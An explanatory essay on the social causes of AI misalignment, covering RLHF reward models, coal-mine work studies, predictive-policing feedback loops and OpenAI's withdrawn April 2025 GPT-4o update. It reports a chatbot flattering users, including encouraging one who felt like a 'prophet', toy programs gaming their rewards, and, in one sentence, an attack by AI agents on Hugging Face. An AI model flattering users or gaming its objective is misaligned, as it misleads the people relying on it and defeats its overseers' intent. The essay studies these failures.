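# How power, labour and resource costs shape AI misalignment

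## Misalignment, oversight and the idea of a sociotechnical system

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what a specified person or group wants. Misalignment is the gap between what they want and what the system does or pursues. Engineers usually look for the cause of that gap in the software, such as the training data, the training method or a badly written goal. The cause can also lie in a company's decisions about what to train for, whom to hire to judge the results, how long to test and how much to spend on checking. Any of these decisions can go wrong while the code runs exactly as written.

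Whether a system is aligned depends on whose purpose one means. For example, a video app company earns its money from advertisements, so its engineers train the app's feed to pick whichever clip will keep a given viewer watching longest. Minutes watched are a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the real goal. Engineers use it because a computer can count minutes but cannot measure whether an evening was well spent. Suppose a student opens the app before bed, intending to watch for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at two in the morning. The feed has done what the company wanted but not what the student wanted, so it is aligned with the company and misaligned with the student. Further study of the code will not show that only one of these descriptions is true.

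A system's principals are the people on whose behalf it is supposed to act, or whose interests count in judging it. The choice of principals is one of the three axes along which the philosopher Travis LaCroix analyses misalignment, but researchers often skip it. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), Dönmez and Falenska searched some 37,000 abstracts in the main archive of research on language technology and narrowed them to 281 papers on the social side of alignment. When readers labelled what each paper was trying to align a system to, the most common label was "underspecified". Abstracts can leave out what a paper goes on to explain, but the papers that Dönmez and Falenska read in full were similarly vague, including about which population's judgements were supposed to count.

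### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A chatbot starts with pre-training, in which engineers adjust a very large network of numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a text in almost any voice, and what it writes may be helpful, rude or wrong. By this point, people have already chosen which websites and languages to include, what to filter out, and how much compute (the processing capacity used to train, run and check AI models) the company will pay for.

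The company then hires raters to compare, score or correct model answers. A rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. The company defines "better" in written instructions and decides who the raters are, what they earn and how long they may spend on each pair.

Nobody could hire enough raters to judge every answer that a model produces in training, so engineers use their choices to train another model, the reward model, which scores answers in their place. In the standard version each answer gets a number, r, and the gap between two numbers gives the chance that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

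P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, raters are predicted to split evenly between them, while a one-point lead for A means that about 73 raters in a hundred would choose A. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The score is therefore another proxy objective, standing in for what raters prefer, which itself stands in for whatever the company hopes to give its users.

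Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the scores to use. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the chatbot towards whatever odd text happens to score best, so engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. In outline, the procedure maximises the average of

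r − β × (drift from the starting model)

where β is a number that the engineers choose.

Whoever sets β is in effect deciding what becomes of the minority view among raters, though they may see it as a purely technical setting. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B, and the starting model was equally likely to give either. With β at 1, the fully trained chatbot gives A 60 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

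After training, a company can give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that comes before the user's message. The company can use it to instruct the chatbot to be brief, refuse certain requests or take a certain tone. Because changing the prompt takes minutes and needs no new training, it matters who has permission to edit it and whether anyone else must agree.

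Before release, staff test the new version on sets of questions, ask specialists to try to break it, and often show it to a small share of users to see whether they approve of its answers and keep coming back. Managers decide which of those results count and who, if anyone, can delay a launch. After release, people and automatic filters review complaints and samples of conversations, and the company can withdraw a version that misbehaves. The budget mostly determines how many people do this work and how quickly anyone acts on what they find.

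Testing and monitoring are forms of oversight, the arrangements by which people or other systems inspect, correct or stop an AI system. Raters inspect answers too, but the chatbot also learns to satisfy their judgements, so a careless judgement can both let a bad answer through and teach the chatbot to give more like it.

Most technical research on alignment concentrates on training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticise existing methods for taking the alignment objectives as given and working only on datasets, architectures and training algorithms. They propose using game theory to design rules under which a self-interested system serves the human goal by pursuing its own. In their example, two greedy agents share a cake, and the one that cuts it must choose its slice last, so it cuts evenly. The rule works, but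 the example starts with a human who wants equal slices, and someone still has to decide whose idea of a fair division the rules should serve.

### What happened in the coal mines

A sociotechnical system, the phrase in that paper's title, is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives through which it works. The term comes from British coal mining. Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London who helped coin it, described its origins in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981). In 1949 the government had recently nationalised the mines, and output was not rising in step with mechanisation. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about a fifth of their shifts.

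Before mechanisation, small groups had taken responsibility for the whole job of getting coal. Eight to Late's *From the coalface*, a blog essay, describes groups of six who worked in pairs over three shifts, each man able to pick up where the last had stopped, and who shared their earnings equally. The mechanised "longwall" method needed dozens of men along one long face. One shift undercut the coal, another shovelled it on to a conveyor, another moved the conveyor forward, and each man kept to a single task. Supervisors took over coordination. Trist and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described this arrangement in a 1951 paper that became the founding text of the field. They argued that it organised mining like factory work, even though managers can keep conditions steady in a factory, while the rock and roof in a mine kept changing.

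Bamforth had also found a better arrangement at the Haighmoor, a new seam in the South Yorkshire pit where he used to work. The men there had proposed crews that swapped jobs and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absence and accidents were low, and output was high. None of this appeared in the 1951 paper. According to Trist, the regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam, arguing that such crews could never work on longwalls and that publicity would raise false hopes. He thought the board really feared losing managerial control. This is one side's account, written thirty years later, but if he is right, the study that started the field left out its most striking evidence because the board controlled access to the mine.

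The board's claim about longwalls was wrong. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the Durham coalfield. The faces were in the same seam at neighbouring pits, and had the same cutting machinery and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own pay. On the other, which they called composite, 41 men worked as one team, rotated through the jobs and split a common wage.

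| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the face spent on work outside the main production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Production cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The output figures allow for differences in the coal and for a worse haulage system on the conventional face. Beyond comparing output, the researchers could trace problems at the coal face to how the men were paid. Cutters were paid by the yard, which made yards cut a proxy objective, and they did not much mind leaving some coal behind for the fillers who came after them. The fillers left an average of 11 per cent of the coal on the face, and the next shift had no reason to object because it was paid extra to clear it.

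The comparison still covers only one face of each kind. Trist and colleagues claim to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size, and they expect that the best conventional faces would beat the worst composite ones. The composite team had also chosen its own members, and it differed from the other in pay as well as rotation, so the comparison can't show which feature caused the difference. Another comparison helps a little. Of two composite teams working side by side in the same pit, the one whose men moved more freely between tasks consistently got 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal.

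Trist writes that the National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results but did not act on them because it was busy closing unprofitable pits. In *The story of socio-technical design*, Mumford (2006) traces how the idea spread through Scandinavia, Western Europe and the United States, and into the design of office computer systems. Its principle of "joint optimization" was that designers should fit the technology and the organisation of work to each other and give the two equal weight. Many companies tried this approach in the 1970s, but in the harsher economy of the 1980s and 1990s most turned to cost cutting and leaner staffing, and the experiments faded.

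### Tracing a failure to a social condition

The comparison with AI is limited because both Durham faces used the same machinery, and the organisation of work changed only what people did around it. With a chatbot, the organisation of work also partly shapes the model itself, because a rater's judgement keeps influencing the model after the rater has left the job. Social conditions can therefore affect an AI system's objectives, meaning what people train or instruct it to do, or the oversight that should have caught a fault.

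Three conditions recur in the cases that critics cite: concentrated power, labour conditions and resource costs. Where power is concentrated, an owner who can rewrite a system prompt overnight may also be able to dismiss anyone who would have objected. Labour conditions can affect both training and oversight. A rater in a hurry may simply pick the longer answer, and the reward model will then score longer answers as better, while a safety monitor at the end of a long shift may miss an important alarm. Resources are also limited, so compute used to check a model can't be used to train the next one. A data centre can produce externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision that caused them. Training objectives don't account for these people, such as neighbours who breathe the data centre's exhaust.

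Such explanations are easier to propose than to confirm, because AI systems also fail when none of these conditions is present. OpenAI researchers once trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same few targets repeatedly and crashing as it went, and never finished the race. The points were a poor proxy for winning, which is enough to explain the failure without blaming the owner's greed or tired raters.

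So anyone who blames a social condition for an AI failure needs evidence for every link in the chain from the condition to the system's behaviour, and must also establish whether the failure would have occurred without the condition. Both requirements apply to each case that follows. In Durham, the pay sheets and the coal left behind provided evidence for the chain, and the composite face gave at least a rough answer about what would have happened without the condition.

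Researchers can rarely test directly whether a condition such as raters' pay caused an AI system to fail, because a company is unlikely to train the same chatbot twice, once with well-paid raters and once with badly paid ones, and publish the difference. The usual substitutes are weaker: what happened when a company reversed a decision, how a rival's system behaved under the same training method, or a laboratory experiment that varies one condition at a time. A condition may also be only part of the cause. A flawed reward model and a rushed launch can both be necessary for the same failure, and a condition that played no part in causing a fault may still determine whether it lasts for an afternoon or a year.

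## The argument that software alone does not explain misalignment

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) contains the fullest recent argument for looking beyond software to explain misalignment. LaCroix starts from the principal-agent model, which economists use when one person hands a job to another. Suppose a homeowner, the principal, hires a builder, the agent, to rewire her house. She wants safe wiring, but he wants to finish by Friday. Because she can't watch him work, she may end up with wiring she would have refused if she had seen it.

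Economists distinguish three gaps in what the homeowner knows. Adverse selection means she can't tell how skilled the builder is before she hires him. Moral hazard means she can't see how much care he takes while he works. Non-verifiability means she may be unable to prove to a court that the wiring is bad, even if she later sees it herself. In economics, conflicting aims are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble. Without these gaps, she could write a contract that paid only for safe wiring, and the builder's hurry would do her no harm. When they exist, even a builder who shared her aims completely could do something she didn't want.

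When LaCroix applies the model to AI, he treats the system as having only the objective that people gave it, unlike a builder, who brings his own wishes to the job. Nobody can write down everything they want, so the objective always leaves something out, which can cause misalignment by itself. Gaps in information can also cause misalignment, even when the objective is right.

### Objectives, information and principals

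LaCroix sorts the sources of misalignment along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the measurable target matches the real goal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American health care, where a model picked out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of treatment as a proxy for how ill a patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had looked for bias but missed this source of it.

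The information axis concerns what people can see and check. A hospital that buys such a model may be unable to find out how it arrives at a score. The principals axis concerns whose purposes count. The hospital may want to spend less while its patients want treatment. LaCroix uses "shareholders" for everyone who builds, deploys, regulates, uses or profits from a system, not only those who own a company's stock, and "stakeholders" for the people the system affects. Many people are both, but he expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups are separate.

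Work on one axis can leave the others untouched or make them worse. Replacing cost with a direct measure of illness would improve the objective of the hospital's model, but it may take a bigger model and records from hundreds of clinics, and doctors will find the result harder to understand. If the developers then publish everything so that anyone can check how the model ranks patients, patients will see that it puts the hospital's budget ahead of their health, but they will still have no say. If the hospital gives them a say, they will disagree with one another, and the developers will struggle to write a single objective. LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal because a fault can arise on any of them alone, but he doesn't claim that they are independent in practice, where a fault on one tends to contribute to faults on the others.

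His information axis conflates misalignment with a failure of oversight. If nobody can check a model, nobody knows whether it does what they want, but it may still do so. The lack of information is not itself misalignment, though it would let misalignment go unnoticed.

Researchers often split alignment into a technical question, how to get values into a machine, and a normative one, which values to put there. LaCroix cites Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) for this split and argues that both questions concern only the objectives axis. He writes that failures on the other two axes arise from "organisational incentives, resource asymmetries, and institutional secrecy", so a company could choose good values, encode them correctly and still fail. This goes too far for the information axis, because networks with millions or billions of parameters are largely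 inscrutable to human observers, as he explains elsewhere in the same paper, and they would remain so in a company that kept no secrets.

LaCroix also predicts that alignment will become harder as a system takes on more kinds of task, spreads to more settings and affects a wider variety of people, because its makers will understand it less and the people it affects will disagree more. He calls this the scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI. His contrasting case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has one narrow job with a clear measure of success. A general chatbot has to suit schools, hospitals and newspapers at once.

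He says the hypothesis is a structural claim, not a formal theorem. It would also be hard to test. He argues later in the paper that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for a complex objective, even in principle, because a reliable measure of the gap would already be a better objective. If he is right, nobody can plot misalignment against system size to see whether it rises.

He concludes from this that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. Review boards and liability law can limit what companies train systems to do, audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can ensure that more people's interests are considered. He thinks that agreeing on a fair procedure for choosing values, as Gabriel and Keeling propose, would ease disputes about principals but would not fix faulty proxies or make models less opaque.

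### Safety problems in real accidents

LaCroix supports his argument with examples rather than data. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three problems from a much-cited 2016 list by Dario Amodei and colleagues, looked for real cases that fitted each one, and asked whether the list's description covered what had gone wrong. They drew on accident investigations, a lawsuit and press reports.

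Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a system from doing harm while it is still learning. Raji and Dobbe apply it to two road deaths, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla on Autopilot. The Tesla crashed into a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016 after Autopilot failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The car did not brake or warn the driver, who could have overridden the system but did nothing. The US National Transportation Safety Board named overreliance on automation among the key causes. It also found that monitoring the driver's contact with the steering wheel, as Autopilot did, failed to keep him engaged.

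Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem was how people engaged with the safety feature, not how it worked. The Board's findings only partly support this conclusion. A poor method of checking a driver's attention is itself a design fault, and software that recognised the truck could have prevented the crash.

Raji and Dobbe use the Netflix Prize to challenge engineers' tendency to see negative side effects as accidents that nobody foresaw. In this contest, Netflix gave outsiders anonymized customer viewing records so that they could build a better recommendation engine. Other researchers showed how to identify customers from the records, customers sued, and Netflix cancelled a follow-up contest. The data that exposed customers also improved the product, so the company had a reason to accept the risk. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down without the unusually strong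 protection that American law gives video records. They note that worries about screen addiction, which carried less legal risk, had done little to change corporate decisions.

Raji and Dobbe's third case concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when good checks take too many resources to make often. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas invested $62 million over five years in an adviser for cancer doctors built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so the system's recommendations were based on official guidelines and journal articles and were often too general to help. When regulators approved a new cancer drug in 2018 on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, experts rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe present the programme's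 closure as a result of this, but the article they cite for the closure dates from 2017, so the drug can't have been the reason. Their point about the data is stronger, because privacy law, not a coding error, led the developers to use a substitute for patient records.

The three cases show that the 2016 list is incomplete, but two researchers picked them for their fit, so they can't show how often AI failures have social causes. Research on industrial disasters gives some wider support. Kroll and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors had known of the weakness, but the organisation did not act on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so good test results for a model are necessary for safety but do not establish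 it. They also argue that many accidents have several contributing causes and no single root cause, which makes it hard to tell how much any one condition mattered.

Raji and Dobbe's broadest complaint is that the usual list covers only what a system does, not what it takes to build one. Developers of face recognition need millions of photographs of people's faces. Raters may sort disturbing material for low pay, and the computing adds to climate change. Raji and Dobbe call these harms of production. They are serious whether or not they affect the finished system, but they do not necessarily cause misalignment. A company could treat its raters badly and still get careful judgements from them, and the model might then work just as its users want.

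Snoswell (2023), in The Conversation, argues on political grounds against treating alignment as a technical matter. He criticises alignment researchers for pursuing goals so vague or narrow that a superintelligent AI could meet them and still do immense harm, and for leaving out exploitative labour, misappropriated data and ecological damage. His main objection is that technologists end up deciding which risks and values count, when public debate and democratic institutions should decide.

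Snoswell's short essay for general readers does not trace any of these problems to the behaviour of a particular system. His complaint that alignment research tends to concentrate on hypothetical future systems is also dated. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that in 2026 the evaluation group METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and classed it as a misalignment incident. Snoswell's objection about power still holds, since real failures make it more pressing to know who decides what counts as a failure.

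### How patrols can chase their own records

LaCroix's recurring example is predictive policing, in which a police force uses a model to decide where to send patrols. The force says it wants less crime. Its model predicts where crime will occur, but it learns from past arrests because nobody can count crimes that never come to light. LaCroix points out that arrests measure police activity better than they measure crime. A neighbourhood that officers have watched closely for years will have more arrests, so the model predicts more crime there, the force sends more officers, and they make more arrests.

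*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) reduces this loop to a model of two districts that is simple enough to follow by hand. The police force divides its patrols according to the crimes already on record in each district. Patrols find crime at each district's true rate, so officers neither invent crimes nor overlook more of them in one district than in the other. Only crimes that patrols find enter the record.

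In this example, a patrol finds a crime on 20 per cent of visits to one district, North, and 10 per cent of visits to the other, South. Each district starts with 10 recorded crimes, and the force sends out 100 patrols in each round. The original model assigns each patrol to a district by random draw. The figures below use averages instead, so some crime counts are fractions.

| Round | Patrols to North | Patrols to South | North's record afterwards | South's record afterwards |
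|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 57 | 43 | 31.4 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 62 | 38 | 43.8 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 65 | 35 | 56.9 | 26.5 |
| 5 | 68 | 32 | 70.6 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 76 | 24 | 144.0 | 43.0 |

North has twice as much crime as South, so a force that wanted patrols in proportion to crime would send it two thirds of them. The model passes that point in round 5 and keeps going. By round 100 North gets more than nine patrols in ten. If p is the share of patrols that go to North, and a and b are the rates at which patrols find crime in North and South, then the new entries in the record come in the ratio

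North : South = p × a : (1 − p) × b

The true ratio is a : b. Each round multiplies it by the ratio of patrols, so North's existing lead counts again every time.

A much smaller difference in crime rates can have the same effect. Ensign and colleagues show that with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the model still ends up sending every patrol to the district with the higher rate. If the rates are equal, the expected split of patrols depends on the starting record, so a district that begins with six of the ten crimes on file can expect to keep getting 60 per cent of the patrols. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it.

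Ensign and colleagues also found a repair that leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The software randomly keeps or discards each newly found crime before it enters the record, and it is more likely to discard crimes from the district that had more patrols. In round 5, for example, it would keep 32 per cent of the crimes found in North and 68 per cent of those found in South. On average that leaves 4.3 crimes from North and 2.2 from South, which matches the true ratio of two to one.

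This example fits LaCroix's axes. Recorded crime is a poor proxy for crime, nobody learns what happens where police don't patrol, and the residents, who feel the effects most, have the least access to the model. But the example complicates his account, which puts much of the blame on years of biased policing. In the Ensign model, the feedback loop runs away even when areas start out equal and officers record everything faithfully. A history of bias would make the result worse, but the loop only requires that the force learn about crime through patrols directed by its own model. This dependence comes from how the force organises its work, and a few lines of code can correct for it.

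The code can't correct everything. If officers in North stop and search people more readily than officers in South, they will find more crime there, and the repaired model will count this as a real difference in crime. The repair also doesn't settle whether people in North want more patrols. Ensign and colleagues used mathematics and simulation, so their work shows how a loop could arise, not that one arose in a given city. Showing that would require comparing the force's patrol records with a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols.

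### Objections and replies

Some researchers would keep questions of power out of alignment by defining it narrowly. Paul Christiano, who works on technical alignment, proposed in 2018 that alignment should mean only that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls this intent alignment and notes that a system that tries to help but makes a mistake still counts as aligned. *Truthful AI* (2021) observes that a system can also be aligned with someone who wants to deceive other people. Defenders of the narrow definition can accept this, because engineers can study how to make a system try to follow instructions while voters and courts decide who may give them.

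Christiano has a practical reason to keep the questions apart. He worries that if companies present bland, inoffensive chatbots as alignment successes, people who dislike the chatbots will turn against all alignment research. Casper replied that he shared this worry but did not accept that work on existential safety is separate from such near-term uses.

Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, doubts that engineering can be neutral about values. A training method may make some goals easy to instil and others nearly impossible, so choosing a method can favour certain values. Market pressure influences which methods companies develop. Grietzer offers this as a plausible possibility, not a finding.

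A simpler reply accepts Christiano's definition. A company may sincerely want accurate answers but hire raters who have too little time to check facts, and end up with a model that has learned to sound confident. The model then fails to do what the company wants, and the raters' working conditions may have been a cause, regardless of whose values should count. The narrow definition removes LaCroix's principals axis but leaves open what causes misalignment. It also relies on a notion of trying that, according to *Alignment of Language Agents*, nobody yet knows how to express mathematically.

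A wide definition has the opposite weakness, because a critic can wait for something bad to happen and then find a sense in which the system was misaligned. Grietzer counts six different problems called alignment, from stopping a takeover by AI agents to securing good long-term outcomes for society. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers often disagree even about what they are trying to align.

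Großmann illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an AI system invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2000 and delights its makers. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, anyone who judged alignment by results would have to say that the system had been misaligned all along. Großmann replies that harm alone can't show misalignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. He compares this to negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known at the time. He argues that critics should likewise define the target before asking whether the system missed it.

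LaCroix's framework needs Großmann's rule because almost every widely used system disappoints some group of stakeholders, and so can be called misaligned with somebody. Calling a system misaligned is informative only if the critic names the group and can show what its members wanted before the failure. Applied strictly, however, the rule favours groups that record what they want. A company has specifications and launch plans, while the people living near its buildings may never have had an occasion to state their wishes. Laws, earlier complaints and obvious interests can serve as evidence where such records are missing. For example, no survey is needed to establish that sick patients wanted a fair chance of care before the hospital's model ranked them.

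The evidence that the social account has most difficulty explaining comes from laboratory experiments. The boat-racing program that circled for points is a case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what the objective was meant to encourage. In goal misgeneralisation, a system performs competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Di Langosco and colleagues produced a well-known example in 2022 with a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the program ran past the coin and kept going right.

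No company was rushing this program to market, and nobody was underpaid to rate its moves. Großmann also cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that training harder against a reward model first improves the true result and then makes it worse. They used another model in place of human raters, so tired or hurried people can't have caused the decline.

The objection succeeds for the toy cases. A defender of the social account might reply that a person still chose the points and placed the coin, and LaCroix says that developers often pick objectives because they are easy to measure. But a researcher's convenient choice in a toy experiment has little to do with power, labour or resource costs. The toy cases don't explain how a fault of this kind reaches the public. The boat harmed nobody because it wasn't in charge of anything. When a product with a similar fault reaches millions of people,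 an explanation also has to cover who tested it, what they found and why it was released anyway.

Engineers can also point out that even a perfectly democratic government would need technical tools. A citizens' assembly might agree on exactly how a chatbot should behave, but its decision would have no effect if nobody could train a chatbot to behave that way. None of the critics disputes this. LaCroix says his view complements technical work rather than replaces it, Großmann says much the same of political and institutional measures, and Snoswell allows that alignment research may be useful. Grietzer goes further and warns that people who look only at current harms can miss technical dangers. For example, researchers who try to make a system more considerate by teaching it to understand social situations may also make it better at manipulation.

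Still, technical tools do not make it less important who controls an AI system, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably does so for whoever gives them. Großmann cites a 2026 paper by Ball and Hackemann, which argues that alignment methods can also be used for censorship. These arguments do not settle the remaining disagreement, which is largely over where money and attention should go.

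### A strong claim and a moderate one

The strong version of this argument is that software alone cannot explain any misalignment. Kroll and colleagues come close to it when they reject questions of risk "from AI" in itself. The coin game is a counterexample. Treating every human decision as a social condition, even where to put a coin, would save the claim. But the claim would then be true of every machine ever built, and it would not explain why one failed and another didn't.

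The moderate claim is that social conditions influence which misalignments arise, which ones get released and which ones go uncorrected. Each part needs its own evidence, and a case may support one part without supporting the others. To show that a condition helped a fault arise, one has to trace its effect on the data, the objective or the instructions, as one can trace the effect of patrols on the police record. To show that it helped a fault get released, one has to know what the company had learned beforehand and who could have delayed the launch. To show that it helped a fault persist, one has to know who noticed the fault, who had the authority to act and what they stood to lose by acting.

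LaCroix argues that technical design alone can't solve alignment. This is a claim about remedies, and neither the success of a technical fix nor the need for an institutional one shows what caused a failure. A software change can fix the policing feedback loop even though the problem began with how the force gathered its records, and a manager can deal with a purely technical fault by withdrawing the product.

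## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Fortune reported at the time that when one user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT responded with enthusiastic encouragement. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

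Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* attributes it to the quirks of the people who judge a model's answers, in this case their liking for praise. The model can learn to look better to these people without improving.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The update therefore meets Großmann's test for calling a system misaligned, because OpenAI had set the target before the model missed it. OpenAI published two explanations of its own mistake, on 29 April and 2 May. In the second, it described its findings on training as an early assessment.

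### How the training changed

OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times since launching it in May 2024. In the second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that engineers often test many small changes to training separately and then combine them in one model. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. Engineers weight each signal, and the weights shape the chatbot's behaviour.

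The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

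OpenAI gave no weights, but invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that training uses only two signals, the primary one and the thumbs, and that someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on thumbs and 1 − w is the weight on the primary signal, the frank answer leads by

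0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w

| Weight on thumbs | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.05 |

Suppose engineers start with 10 per cent of the weight on thumbs ratings and test two changes, each of which adds another 20 percentage points. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, so both look safe. Together they put the flattering answer ahead, and training makes flattery more likely. In the real update, the changes to memory and data would have worked less directly, but separate tests could have missed their combined effect for the same reason.

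In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer soon after reading it. The owner of the bad business plan may not regret the encouragement until the money is gone, and a rating given earlier can't reflect that regret.

According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in February 2026, OpenAI researchers also showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. Because users made these choices, the working conditions of paid raters can't explain why they rewarded flattery.

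### What the tests showed

Before release, OpenAI ran the model through what it calls offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but it mostly used them to track progress rather than to stop a launch. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

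OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to some users and keeping others on the old version. When users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the new version caused it. OpenAI compared the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Users' thumbs ratings were weak evidence that the update was good for them. OpenAI had trained the model partly on these ratings and then tested it partly on them, so any flaw in the ratings as a measure of quality would affect both the training and the test. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about seven people in a test group of 10,000. Even if the update had made all seven much worse, the average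 rating would barely have changed, and some of them might have pressed thumbs-up.

Only an informal check raised a concern. Staff who know the Model Spec well talk to each new version and judge how it feels, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's managers had to choose between this judgement and the favourable numbers. They released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

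OpenAI's account and later journalism differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version seemed off, according to one of its members. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the version's sycophancy.

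Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. OpenAI said that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But if the employees are right, managers had a more specific warning than OpenAI's account suggests, and it came from the people whose job was to judge the model's tone.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

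OpenAI described the earlier version as more balanced, but it was also criticised as sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and that staff called it GG and the withdrawn version HH. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The *Journal* report in To Vima also describes the restored model as sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

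The worst of the flattery therefore lasted a few days, but a milder form remained in the default model for months. In March, before HH was released to the public, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of distress.

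### Usage as a measure of success

OpenAI started as a research non-profit, and some of its staff questioned why it should count users. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that hiring an audience measurement company in early 2023 was controversial. By April 2025, when he was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees said HH stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily.

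In its published accounts, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the A/B results but does not say how much they counted in the decision. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the *Times* that the company watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is often a fair assumption, but people, like the student with the video feed, can also keep returning to something they would rather use less.

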